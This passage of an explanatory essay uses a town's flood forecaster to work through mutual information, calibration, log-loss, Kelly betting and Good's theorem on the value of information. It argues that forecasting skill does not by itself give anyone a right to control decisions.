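# Predictive information and the right to control: does forecasting skill justify acting on a model's predictions?

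## The question: does predicting well justify taking control?

Predictive information is the amount, in bits, by which present knowledge reduces uncertainty about something that has not happened yet. Researchers use this concept from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to describe how much a record, a sensor or a forecast reveals about the future. Control is a different subject with two separate literatures, one in engineering about how far an action can move a system and one in political philosophy about who has the right to take that action. When a model forecasts floods, harvests or the size of a fish stock better than anything else available, it can seem that somebody ought to act on its forecasts. It may then seem that the people who run the model ought to be the ones who act.

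### A river, a gate and a forecaster

Suppose a town has a relief gate on its river. High water comes in 20% of weeks. A forecaster warns the town about the coming week in 25% of weeks and stays silent in the rest. High water follows 68% of the warnings and 4% of the silences. Nothing the town does affects whether high water comes, and the gate affects only the damage.

In a typical hundred weeks, this decent but not exceptional forecaster gives the town 25 warnings, of which 17 come true and eight are false alarms. High water also comes in three of the 75 weeks without a warning.

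To say how decent, one needs a score and something to compare it with. The natural comparison is the base-rate forecast, which gives the long-run frequency every week: 20%, whatever the sky looks like. A common score is log-loss, the negative logarithm (to base 2, if the answer is to come out in bits) of the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened. Someone who says 20% every week loses 2.32 bits in a week of high water and 0.32 bits in a week without it. The average is 0.722 bits, and nobody can do better in the long run without some signal to go on. That floor is the entropy of the outcome Y:

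H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y) = 0.722 bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, it ranges from zero, when the answer is certain, to one bit, when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the forecaster has just issued a warning, and the true chance of high water this week is 68%. If the town keeps using 20%, its expected log-loss will be higher than if it used 68%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. It is the expected extra log-loss from using a distribution Q when P is true.

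D(P||Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

Bialek and Tishby's *Predictive Information* describes this quantity as the extra space that signals from P take up when stored in a code designed for Q.

After a warning: 0.68 log₂(0.68/0.20) + 0.32 log₂(0.32/0.80) = 0.778 bits

After silence: 0.04 log₂(0.04/0.20) + 0.96 log₂(0.96/0.80) = 0.160 bits

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on their order. Using 68% when the truth is 20% gives a divergence of 0.704 bits, and swapping the two gives 0.778 bits.

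Mutual information is the average of these divergences over the signals S that the town might receive:

I(S;Y) = Σ P(s) D(P(Y|s) || P(Y)) = 0.25 × 0.778 + 0.75 × 0.160 = 0.314 bits

We can also get the same number by subtracting the average uncertainty that remains after a signal (0.408 bits) from the town's initial uncertainty (0.722 bits).

| What the town hears | Share of weeks | Chance of high water | Entropy | Divergence from base rate |
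|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecaster at all | – | 20% | 0.722 bits | – |
| Warning | 25% | 68% | 0.904 bits | 0.778 bits |
| Silence | 75% | 4% | 0.242 bits | 0.160 bits |
| Average with the forecaster | 100% | 20% | 0.408 bits | 0.314 bits |

The table shows that a warning leaves the town more uncertain than it was before, because 68% is closer to 50% than 20% is. The warning is still much more informative than the other signal, because it changes the town's probabilities far more. Information reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular message can increase it.

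A perfect forecaster would supply all 0.722 bits, so this one removes about 44% of the uncertainty that a base-rate forecast leaves. Forecast skill is this kind of improvement over a reference forecast. The 44% figure assumes that the forecaster, or the town, assigns the right probabilities to the two signals, 68% and 4%. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and real forecasters don't achieve it automatically.

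The mutual information would still be 0.314 bits whether high water meant damp cellars or a lost bridge, and even if the town had no gate. It is also symmetric, so a visitor who sees the high-water mark on a wall learns, on average, 0.314 bits about whether there was a warning that week, but gains no power over the forecaster.

### Predictive information and policy

The term "predictive information" has a narrower origin than the use made of it above. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define it as the mutual information between the past and the future of a time series. An observer has watched a stream of data for a time T and wants to know about the next stretch, of length T′. Before looking at the record, the observer can say only that some futures are likelier than others. The record narrows that distribution, and predictive information is the average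 narrowing:

I_pred(T,T′) = ⟨ log₂ [ P(future | past) / P(future) ] ⟩

where the brackets stand for an average over all pairs of past and future. If the statistics of the stream do not drift over time, the formula becomes a sum of three entropies, S(T) + S(T′) − S(T+T′).

A run of fair coin tosses contains no predictive information. Each toss adds one bit of entropy, so the entropy of a hundred past tosses plus that of a hundred future ones equals the entropy of all two hundred, and the difference is zero. Every toss is uncertain, but past tosses don't help predict future ones. The same subtraction cancels any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to the length of the record. Bialek and Tishby point out that the fraction of the recorded information that bears on the future therefore shrinks towards zero as an observer keeps watching. Most of what anyone observes is useless for prediction,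 which is one reason to value the part that is useful.

Under this definition, predictive information is a property of the data, not of any particular model. If the town's forecaster uses only the river's past, the 0.314 bits are a lower limit on the predictive information in that past, and a better forecaster might extract more. The term can also usefully cover the information that a forecast, or anything else known now, gives about a single later outcome. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) extends it this way, using the mutual information between the context available at one time and a task outcome some steps later. The paper also cautions that this measure does not show the direction of cause, since a common outside command can make two processes predictable without either causing the other. In the town, rain in the hills similarly causes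 both the warning and the high water, so stopping the warning would not lower the river.

So far nobody has touched the gate. A policy is a rule that says which action to take given what is observed. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) write it as α(a|s), the probability of choosing action a given sensor state s, in *Higher coordination with less control*. The town has two signals and two actions, so it has four deterministic policies: always open the gate, never open it, open it only on a warning, or open it only when there is no warning. The damage differs between these policies, but the information is 0.314 bits under all four because the gate has no effect on the water.

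That constancy is a special feature of the town. Zahedi, Ay and Der worked with simulated robots whose movements changed what their sensors registered next, so predictive information depended on the policy, and their learning rule adjusted the policy to increase it. Chains of coupled robots came to move in a coordinated way. In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) added predictive information to the reward for specific tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it. The two aims conflicted because a balanced pole stays put, whereas high predictive information requires sensor readings that vary widely as well as predictably. They concluded that the combination is not generally advisable. It sped up learning considerably only on hard tasks, and the faster learning came with worse final performance. This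 result concerns one learning method and a one-step approximation of the measure, but it is enough to show that a policy that increases predictive information is not necessarily better at its task.

### Two meanings of "control authority"

The phrase "control authority" is a small trap, because it has an engineering sense and a political one and both are perfectly respectable.

In engineering, control authority is an actuator's ability to affect a system. *Control Authority Issues in Aircraft Conceptual Design* (Kay, Mason and colleagues, 1993) traces an aircraft's control authority to the size and placement of its control surfaces. Too much authority adds weight and drag, and too little can make the whole design fail. Aircraft traditionally need the most authority at low airspeed and in gusts, so a tail that is ample at cruising speed may be barely enough on the approach to a runway. Control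 theory generalizes this idea. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) defines the reachable set as all the states a system can reach from a given start by a given time under the permitted controls. It calls a system controllable if some permitted control can take it from any state to any other in finite time.

"Authority" can mean either a capacity or a right, so it is clearer to use separate names. *Capacity to control* is how far the available actions can move the outcome. *Entitlement to control* is the moral or legal right to take those actions. Lawyers and political philosophers use "authority" in the second sense, to mean a right to decide and often a right to have others comply. On an airliner, the rudder needs enough authority in the first sense to hold the nose straight when an engine fails. The captain has authority in the second sense to take over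 from the co-pilot, even when the co-pilot is flying better.

Capacity is itself distinct from prediction, though the notation encourages confusion. One measure of capacity, called empowerment, is also a mutual information. As *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) sets it out, empowerment is the largest mutual information obtainable between a sequence of actions and the state that results:

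E(x₀) = max I(X_T ; U₀,…,U_{T−1} | x₀)

Here x₀ is the starting state, the U's are the actions, X_T is the state at time T, and the maximum is over ways of choosing the actions. Empowerment is measured in bits, as the forecast was, but it links actions, rather than a signal, to an outcome.

When the result depends only on the actions, with everything else held fixed, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the actions can reach. Csaky (2026) proves this in a working draft, *Prediction and Empowerment*, and uses it to show that an agent can identify a hidden state perfectly, however many bits it contains, and still have zero empowerment. An agent can also have arbitrarily high empowerment while learning nothing about the hidden state. The town's two actions lead to the same result for the water, so its empowerment over the water is log₂ 1, or zero bits. In a high-water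 week, they lead to two different results for the damage, so its empowerment over the damage is one bit. A better forecaster would not change either figure, and a second gate would not improve the forecast.

### The argument

With the terms separated, the inference from prediction to control needs four premises.

1. The model's forecasts carry information about the outcome.
2. That information raises what a decision-maker can achieve.
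3. The policy that exploits it will achieve this.
4. Whoever can achieve the better outcome this way is entitled to.

Therefore forecasting skill justifies control.

People rarely separate the steps of this argument, and much of its appeal comes from running them together. If foresight is for acting on, the person with the most foresight looks like the right person to act. Bialek and colleagues make a credible case for the first half. They argue that we gather sensory information to guide our actions, and since acting takes time, only information about the future can help; nonpredictive information is "useless to the organism". This makes prediction necessary for usefulness but not sufficient, and they don't claim otherwise. Their examples of expertise are a basketball player passing to where a teammate is about to be, a chess master and an investor. All three already have the ball, the pieces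 or the money, and nobody disputes their right to use them. Because the ability and the right to act are in place before the prediction starts, they are easy to overlook.

In *the trouble with making predictions*, from a personal newsletter, Nottingham makes a bolder argument that anyone who models something well enough to be confident about it should understand what drives it well enough to change it. Nottingham uses this to question most forecasting, not to claim that forecasters should rule. The river is a counterexample, since a forecaster can know the hills and clouds well and still have no way to control the rain.

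The argument that predicting well justifies taking control resembles an old case against democracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out that case: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, those who know should rule, and so the elite should rule. The forecaster's claim is weaker in one way, because the forecaster knows only how likely high water is, whereas Plato's philosophers were supposed to know what ought to be done.

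Each of the four premises can fail while the ones before it hold.

The claim that the forecasts carry information can be wrong because that information was measured on a finite record. A forecaster tuned on the last decade's floods may predict those floods well but not others, and a change upstream can make even an accurate record out of date.

A prediction can carry real information and still improve nobody's prospects. If the gate has rusted shut, the town floods whether or not it hears the warning. If opening the gate has no downside, the town should open it every week, with or without a warning. In *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control: Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the power of predictions by how much their best use reduces control costs.

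A policy that looks best under a model may work poorly in practice, because past patterns do not guarantee what will follow an intervention. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic examples from fisheries to show that choosing the model with the best forecast scores can lead to worse catches or smaller stocks, even as the manager becomes more convinced that the science supports his decisions. The town avoids the worst of this problem only because, by stipulation, its gate cannot disturb the water that the forecaster predicts.

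A forecaster may meet every other condition and still not be entitled to control the gate. Suppose the gate keeps the market square dry by letting the river flood a farmer's meadow. The forecaster's 0.314 bits are information about the river, not about whether the square matters more than the meadow or who should decide that. The forecaster can also easily pass the warning to whoever already keeps the gate, which gives the town the full benefit of the information without handing over control. Authority needs some justification beyond knowledge. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls leaving out that justification the expert/boss fallacy.

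## What measured predictive information tells us about a model

The first premise of the argument is that a model's forecasts carry information about the outcome. Nobody can observe this information directly, but a town can compute a score by comparing its forecaster's predictions with what then happened on the river. For log-loss, the score is exactly related to the information, which explains how a forecaster can know a good deal about the river and still score worse than someone who knows nothing.

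### The score and the information

Write P(y|s) for the true chance of outcome y after signal s, and Q(y|s) for the chance that the forecaster states. The expected log-loss after that signal is

−Σ P(y|s) log₂ Q(y|s)

Since log₂ Q equals log₂ P minus log₂ (P/Q), this sum splits into the entropy that remains after the signal and the divergence D(P||Q), which is the penalty for stating Q when P is true. Averaging over the signals gives

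expected loss = H(Y|S) + average D(P(Y|s) || Q(Y|s))

A base-rate forecast loses H(Y), and H(Y) − H(Y|S) is the mutual information. The forecaster's expected gain over the base-rate forecast is therefore

gain = I(S;Y) − average D(P(Y|s) || Q(Y|s))

Because a divergence is never negative, no forecaster can gain more from the signal than the information it carries, and only a forecaster who states the true probabilities gains all of it. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, credits this result to DelSole's 2004 work on climate. Catt defines a method's exploitation ratio as the share of the available information that the method gains.

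Now give the town a second forecaster, who warns in exactly the same weeks as the first but has far too much confidence. The first says 68% with a warning and 4% otherwise, which is right. The second says 99% and 0.1%. Over a typical hundred weeks their losses in bits are as follows, with rounding:

| What happens | Weeks | Base rate (20%) | Calibrated (68% or 4%) | Overconfident (99% or 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
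| Warning, then high water | 17 | 39.5 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| Warning, no high water | 8 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 53.2 |
| Silence, then high water | 3 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 29.9 |
| Silence, no high water | 72 | 23.2 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 100 | 72.2 | 40.8 | 83.4 |

The overconfident forecaster loses 0.11 bits a week more than the base-rate forecast. Almost all of the loss comes from eleven bad weeks. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.314 bits of information minus an average divergence of 0.426 bits is −0.112 bits.

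Yet both forecasters give the town the same information, because one says "99%" in exactly the weeks when the other says "68%". Mutual information depends on which weeks a forecaster tells apart, not on the probabilities stated. A forecaster who swapped the two numbers, saying 4% in the dangerous weeks and 68% in the quiet ones, would also convey 0.314 bits, but would score 1.27 bits a week worse than always forecasting the base rate.

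This is why the town can get the information back. It keeps a tally, finds that high water follows 68% of the "99%" forecasts and 4% of the "0.1%" ones, and from then on reads those forecasts as 68% and 4%. This recalibration removes the whole penalty. More generally, Bröcker (2008) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score of all forecasts that can be constructed from the original forecast alone, under any strictly proper score. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can optimise it on average only by stating the true probabilities.

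Calibration alone is easy to achieve, as Bröcker also notes, because the base rate is always a calibrated forecast. A forecaster who sees every sign of rain in the hills and still forecasts the 20% base rate each week is perfectly calibrated but discards 0.314 bits of information. The divergence in the formula includes this loss if S stands for everything the forecaster knows. Recalibration can't recover the discarded information, because the forecasts the town receives don't contain it.

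A policy that takes the stated numbers at face value doesn't benefit from the possibility of correcting them. Suppose the town evacuates the riverside whenever the stated chance of high water exceeds 90%, because it will accept one needless evacuation in ten. With the overconfident forecaster, it evacuates 25 times in a hundred weeks, eight of them needlessly. With recalibrated numbers, it would never evacuate. But a policy of opening the gate on any warning works equally well with either forecaster, because it doesn't use the number.

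The correction also takes time. Calibration is a property of a forecasting system over many occasions, so one forecast is not enough to assess it, as *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) points out. Even a year of forecasts may not be enough. If the true risk is 4% in each of the year's 39 silent weeks, there is a 20% chance that none of them has high water, and then the town has no reason from its tally to doubt the 0.1%.

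### How climate science came to count in bits

Weather and climate researchers needed a measure of predictability that didn't depend on any one forecaster's numbers. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, call an outcome unpredictable if nothing observed beforehand would change its probabilities, as with a coin toss. Predictability therefore requires a difference between two distributions: the forecast distribution, which takes account of today's observations, and the climatological distribution, which doesn't. (The second is the base rate under another name.)

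In 2002 Kleeman proposed measuring that difference by relative entropy, also called KL divergence. His measure applies to a single forecast from a particular starting state. Two years later DelSole averaged it over starting states and obtained the mutual information. In the town, Kleeman's measure is 0.778 bits for a warning and 0.160 bits for a silence, and DelSole's average is 0.314 bits. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) reports that such measures have found widespread use in climate science.

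Relative entropy is useful in practice because it stays the same under any reversible change of scale, such as switching from a river's height to the logarithm of its flow, and because it counts a shift in the forecast as well as a narrowing. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022), a study of El Niño, separates it into a "signal" part and a "dispersion" part. This distinction changed how some researchers explain why forecasts are better in some periods than in others. They had traditionally attributed the variation to how unstable the starting conditions were. Kleeman's review *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability* (2011) describes a second cause, which is that the system may start far from its normal state and can take a long time to return. Preliminary calculations suggested to him that this second cause matters more in some weather and climate applications.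 The town's warning is informative in a similar way, because 68% is far from 20%.

As a forecast reaches further ahead, its distribution usually spreads until it matches the climatology, and the divergence between the two falls to zero. DelSole and Tippett cite atmospheric models in which small errors double about every 1.8 days, which suggests a limit of roughly two weeks for ordinary weather. Slower parts of the system, such as sea surface temperature and soil moisture, remain predictable for longer and make the atmosphere somewhat predictable for longer too.

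This work also gives two reasons to be careful with figures quoted for a model. The first is that a model can be highly predictable in itself without predicting the world. *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II* shows that the mutual information between forecasts and the real state cannot exceed the average predictability of either the real system or the forecast system. If a model's simulated floods follow neatly from its simulated rain, that predictability only sets an upper limit on how much information its forecasts could provide about real floods.

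The figure also depends on the climatology. A forecaster gets no credit for saying that summer will be warmer than winter, because the climatology already includes the seasons. Nor does anyone get credit for predicting global warming if the climatology includes it, which DelSole and Tippett find unsatisfactory. They propose a total that adds the mutual information to the divergence between the new climatology and the old one. Suppose the town's archive comes from a drier century, when high water came in only 10% of weeks. Against that old base rate, the calibrated forecaster gains 0.378 bits a week. Of this, 0.064 bits come from knowing that the rate is now 20%, which anyone could learn by counting recent floods, and the other 0.314 bits come from the warnings.

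### Measuring information before choosing a model

A single figure also hides how the information varies with lead time. Catt defines forecastability at horizon h as the mutual information between what the forecaster has available now and the outcome h steps later. Plotted against h, it makes a forecastability profile:

F(h) = I(Y at time t+h ; information available at time t)

Take a series in which each value is φ times the last one plus fresh Gaussian noise. Its profile is −½ log₂(1 − φ²ʰ). With φ = 0.3, the present value supplies 0.07 bits about the next step and only 0.006 bits about the one after, so no amount of modelling will improve much on the base rate beyond the first step. With φ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.68 bits for the next step and still 0.32 bits at ten steps. (The text of the paper puts the ten-step figure more than twice as high, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

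Profiles need not fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. In another of Catt's examples, a monthly series depends on the previous month and on the same month a year earlier. The present value supplies about 0.2 bits one month ahead, less than 0.001 bits at six months, and about 0.7 bits at twelve months. An analyst who stopped at the first uninformative horizon would miss the most informative one, at twelve months. In *On the Limits of Prediction*, Catt (2026) therefore recommends working with all the horizons at which the information exceeds a chosen threshold, even if they are not consecutive.

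The underlying identities are old, as Catt says, but the profile changes the order of work. Before building a model, an analyst can check whether the data contain enough information at the horizon that matters. If they do and a model still scores badly, the model is at fault. If they don't, a more elaborate model won't help, and the analyst needs better data, such as readings from a rain gauge in the hills. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Predictability of Complex Systems* for estimating the upper limit on accuracy, since researchers can use it to judge whether further work on their algorithms is likely to improve accuracy.

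Some evidence suggests that measured predictive information helps anticipate forecast error in practice. Catt reports companion work on more than 42,000 time series, in which mutual information computed only from the training data correlated with later forecast error at between −0.41 and −0.72 for five of six sampling frequencies. Correlations of this size can help an analyst choose where to focus effort, but they are hardly strong enough to replace a test of the finished model.

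A very low figure is the most useful, because it tightly limits how much any method can tell any user. By Pinsker's inequality, the signals can move the probabilities on average by at most the square root of half the information in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). For the town's 0.314 bits, that limit is 33 percentage points, and the actual average is 24. The limit approaches zero as the information does, and a forecast that never changes anyone's probabilities can't improve their decisions.

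### Why the number is hard to measure

All of this assumes that we know the true probabilities. In practice we have only a limited record, which tends to make signals look more informative than they are.

Suppose the town has two years of records and someone proposes the week of the year, numbered 1 to 52, as a predictor. Suppose also that high water has no season and each week is independent of the others. Each number occurs twice in the record. The two weeks that share a number will have the same outcome 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and in those cases the number appears to determine the outcome completely. The measured entropy left after accounting for the week number is only 0.32 bits, out of about 0.715 in a record of that length. The town would measure nearly 0.4 bits of information in a worthless signal, which is more than its real forecaster provides.

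Shuffling the outcomes reveals the mistake. A shuffled record has no real connection between week number and flood, so if it also yields about 0.4 bits, the original figure is not evidence of one. Catt recommends this kind of test, and advises using at least 200 observations and at most three past values as inputs. Adding inputs cannot reduce the true information, but it makes the estimate less reliable, and with many inputs the measurement may be as much work as building a forecasting model.

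The alternative is to fit the forecaster on one set of weeks and score it on another. By the identity above, its expected gain on new weeks cannot exceed the information, so apart from luck, any error in this estimate is on the low side. The error can be large. The overconfident forecaster had a gain of −0.11 bits when the information was 0.314 bits. But this method quickly rules out the week numbers, because a table that assigns 0% or 100% to most weeks has an infinite loss the first time one of those forecasts is wrong.

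The protection fails if information about the test outcomes gets into the model's fitting data or inputs, which machine-learning researchers call leakage. A two-week flood may have its first week in the fitting set and its second in the test set. Or a clerk may fill in the warning log after the river has risen, so that the "warning" already reflects the flood it is supposed to predict. The score will then overstate how well the model can forecast floods in advance.

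David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in 2020 that there is also a limit no method can avoid. If a method must give a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution, the bound can grow only with the logarithm of the number of records. A version of the birthday problem shows why. Suppose that in 1,000 records a long code number matches the outcome every time, and no number appears twice. The true information could be thousands of bits. But a source with only a million equally likely numbers, which has 20 bits of entropy, would also produce 1,000 different ones about 61% of the time. Such a method therefore cannot certify more than 20 bits, and a thousand times as many records would raise that only to 40. This doesn't affect the town, because a yes-or-no outcome never contains more than one bit, but it matters for claims of many bits about a whole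 weather map or a page of text.

Even a perfectly measured figure may describe information that nobody can use. Suppose the forecaster sends each warning through a modern public-key cipher. The encrypted message still determines the original, so its mutual information with the flood is still 0.314 bits. For anyone without the key it is worth nothing, because no feasible computation will extract the warning. Yilun Xu and co-authors introduced V-information in 2020 to deal with this. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a given user is able to apply. Then

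V-information = lowest expected log-loss in V without the signal − lowest expected log-loss in V with it

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule. With a smaller V, processing a signal can increase its V-information, though it can never increase its mutual information. Decrypting the message, for example, raises the V-information from zero to 0.314 bits. V-information is usually the more relevant measure of how much a model has learned, since a test on new data measures what that model extracted and gives little evidence of what a better one might have found.

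### What the number leaves out

Suppose that the town has measured its 0.314 bits correctly. The figure still belongs to the river on which the town measured it. If a new reservoir upstream halves the risk in every week, the forecaster will give the same warnings as before, but high water will follow only 34% of them and 2% of the silences. The information falls to 0.132 bits. If the forecaster goes on saying 68% and 4%, the gain over the new base rate is a mere 0.038 bits. Catt warns that after such a shift it may take a good deal of new data to measure the information again. (A policy that acts on the forecasts can cause a shift of its own.)

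Because mutual information is symmetric, it also does not depend on whether the signal came before or after the flood. The clerk's late entries would have higher mutual information with the flood than any genuine warning given beforehand.

Finally, measured predictive information is an average, and very different forecasters can have similar averages. Suppose a third forecaster warns of a flood in only 11 weeks out of a hundred and is right every time, but misses the other nine floods. That forecaster supplies 0.301 bits, slightly less than the 0.314 bits of the first, who misses three floods and raises eight false alarms. The ranking also depends on which score is used. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, is 0.160 for the base-rate forecast. The first forecaster improves it by 0.077 and the third by 0.079, so the third ranks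 higher on this score. Bröcker expected rankings to depend on the score in cases like this, where neither forecaster could reproduce the other's forecasts by adding noise to their own. The town's choice between them should depend on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed flood, which neither score measures.

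## What a forecast is worth to someone who has to choose

The argument's second premise is that predictive information raises what a decision-maker can achieve. Decision value measures this as the rise in expected utility that a forecast allows a particular person with particular options. It usually can't be calculated from the number of bits of information alone. The best-known exception is a gambler for whom the decision value equals the number of bits, and this example is the strongest support for the premise.

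### A gambler with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, described a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. Each game is a toss-up and each bet pays even money. If the wire made no errors, he would bet everything he had on every game and double his money each time.

If the wire is right only 90% of the time, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.8 with each bet. After 20 bets, it is about 127,000 times the starting sum. But that figure averages a 12% chance of having about a million times the starting sum with an 88% chance of having nothing, and a gambler who keeps staking everything is certain to go broke eventually.

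Kelly therefore has him stake a fixed fraction f of his money. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run he wins 90% of his bets, so his rate of growth, in doublings per bet, is

G = 0.9 log₂(1 + f) + 0.1 log₂(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If he stakes 80% of his money each time, then

G = 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531

and his money grows by about 44% per bet. The mutual information between the wire's message and the result is also 0.531 bits, because the result has one bit of entropy and 0.469 bits remain after the message.

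The two numbers agree for other bets too. Suppose that after each signal s the gambler divides all his money among the possible outcomes, with a share b(y|s) on outcome y, and that a winning unit stake on y returns o(y). The odds are fair when o(y) = 1/P(y). His growth rate is then

G = Σ P(s,y) log₂ [b(y|s) / P(y)]

Multiplying and dividing by P(y|s) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

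G = I(S;Y) − average D(P(Y|s) || b(Y|s))

The gambler's money grows fastest when he bets in proportion to the true probabilities. The divergence is then zero, and his growth rate is exactly I(S;Y). If he bets in proportion to wrong beliefs, his growth rate falls by exactly the divergence. The same identity appears in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022). With stated probabilities in place of shares of money, it also gives a forecaster's improvement in log-loss over the base rate.

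At fair odds, a bet on high water in the town's river would return 5 times the stake, and a bet against it would return 1.25 times. Someone who divided their money between the two bets each week in proportion to the calibrated forecaster's probabilities would typically multiply it by about 80,000 in a year. Someone who did the same with the overconfident forecaster's 99% and 0.1% would typically have less than 2% of their money left.

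Kelly showed that the signal adds I(S;Y) to the growth rate even when the odds are not fair, provided that the bookmaker takes no cut, but real bookmakers take one. If a bookmaker returns 1.90 instead of 2 for each unit staked on a toss-up, a gambler must be right more than 52.6% of the time to profit. A signal that is right 52% of the time carries a little information (0.0012 bits), but a gambler who relies on it does best not to bet.

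In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had language models bet on a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season against real bookmakers' odds with a margin of about 5.3%. Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The margin probably doesn't explain all of the losses, since the researchers also judged the models' betting strategies crude compared with those of human experts. They also point out that a bettor has to beat the market, not just the base rate. With no margin, the growth rate of the bettor's money is the divergence of the market's probabilities from the truth minus the divergence of the bettor's own, so a good forecaster still loses if the market's probabilities are slightly more accurate.

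Kelly wrote that his result depends on the gambler being able to reinvest his winnings and vary the size of his bets. He contrasted this with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week without reinvesting. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the more likely winner. With the 90% wire, he makes 80 cents a week on average from 0.531 bits. With a wire that is right 55% of the time, he makes 10 cents a week on average from 0.0072 bits. The weaker wire provides less than a seventieth of the information but an eighth of the winnings, so a bit no longer has a fixed value.

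### Investors get at most a doubling per bit

Most investors can only buy the assets on offer and can't bet separately on every outcome, as Kelly's gambler can. Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988) that Kelly's equality then becomes an upper limit. A signal raises the growth rate of an investor's wealth by at most I(S;Y), so each bit at most doubles the resulting wealth.

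Their proof starts with the cost of a mistake. Suppose that prices follow a distribution F, with density f, while an investor believes G, with density g. Let W_F and W_G be the factors by which the best portfolio for F and the best portfolio for G multiply wealth. The investor's loss of growth from holding the wrong portfolio is

E_F log₂(W_F/W_G) = D(F||G) + E_F log₂[(W_F/W_G)(g/f)]

The last term is at most log₂ E_G[W_F/W_G], because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. This bound is at most zero, because if G were true, the expected ratio of any portfolio's wealth to that of the best portfolio for G would be at most 1. So the mistake costs at most D(F||G). An investor who ignores a signal s makes this mistake by using P(Y) when P(Y|s) is true. Averaged over the signals, ignoring them costs at most I(S;Y).

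The gain can also be zero. In Barron and Cover's example, one stock always keeps its value and another falls to either a half or three-quarters of its price, with equal probability. An investor who knows in advance which fall is coming has one bit of information about the market, but gains nothing from it because the first stock is the better choice either way.

### Free information

Barron and Cover remark that "information never hurts". A theorem published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967 makes the same point about decisions in general: if information is free, getting it before choosing never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is equally correct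 relative to its evidence. Good answered that using the additional evidence can raise expected utility. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

The proof is short. Let u(a,y) be the utility of action a when the outcome is y. Someone who waits for the signal can choose the best action for each one, and someone who doesn't wait must choose a single action for all of them:

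Σ_s max_a Σ_y P(s,y) u(a,y) ≥ max_a Σ_s Σ_y P(s,y) u(a,y)

The left side can't be smaller, because anyone who has heard the signal can still take the action they would have taken without it. The two sides are equal if the same action is best after every signal. Otherwise the information has positive value. Good's theorem therefore guarantees that free information is worth at least zero, but the second premise requires a stronger guarantee.

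Even this guarantee has conditions, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out several that are easy to miss. Getting the information must not change the situation. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The decision-maker must also be certain that he will update correctly on what he learns and then choose the best action. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but then picks the worst option.

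Good's theorem also depends on how people evaluate actions. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to leave a visible thousand dollars alone. Suppose you may look inside first, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. Some theories rate an action by what it is evidence of, and not only by what it causes. An agent who follows such a theory will take the thousand after looking, whatever is in the box. Beforehand, the agent treats that choice as evidence that the million isn't there, and so refuses to look even though looking is free.

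Acquiring information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971. If insurers also heard the flood warning, for instance, they might stop selling cover in the weeks when the town wanted it. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can have negative value for someone who has a range of probabilities and judges each action by its worst case, unless they are allowed to ignore the information. Because of such cases, Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without its presuppositions.

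For a town with a forecaster, the condition most likely to fail is that the decision-maker's probabilities are accurate. Good's theorem is about what he expects according to those probabilities. If they are wrong, he can expect to gain from a forecast but actually lose by using it.

### Pricing the river forecast

The town's situation is less flexible than the gambler's. Its gate is either open or shut, and it can't reinvest the floods it avoids.

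Suppose that opening the gate costs 10, perhaps in compensation for a flooded meadow, and prevents a loss of 40 if high water comes. Without a forecast, the town can open the gate every week at a cost of 10, or never open it and lose 0.2 × 40 = 8 a week on average. It should never open it. With the calibrated forecaster, the town opens the gate after a warning, because an expected loss of 0.68 × 40 = 27.2 is more than 10. After a silence it leaves the gate shut, because 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 is less than 10. Its expected cost per week is now

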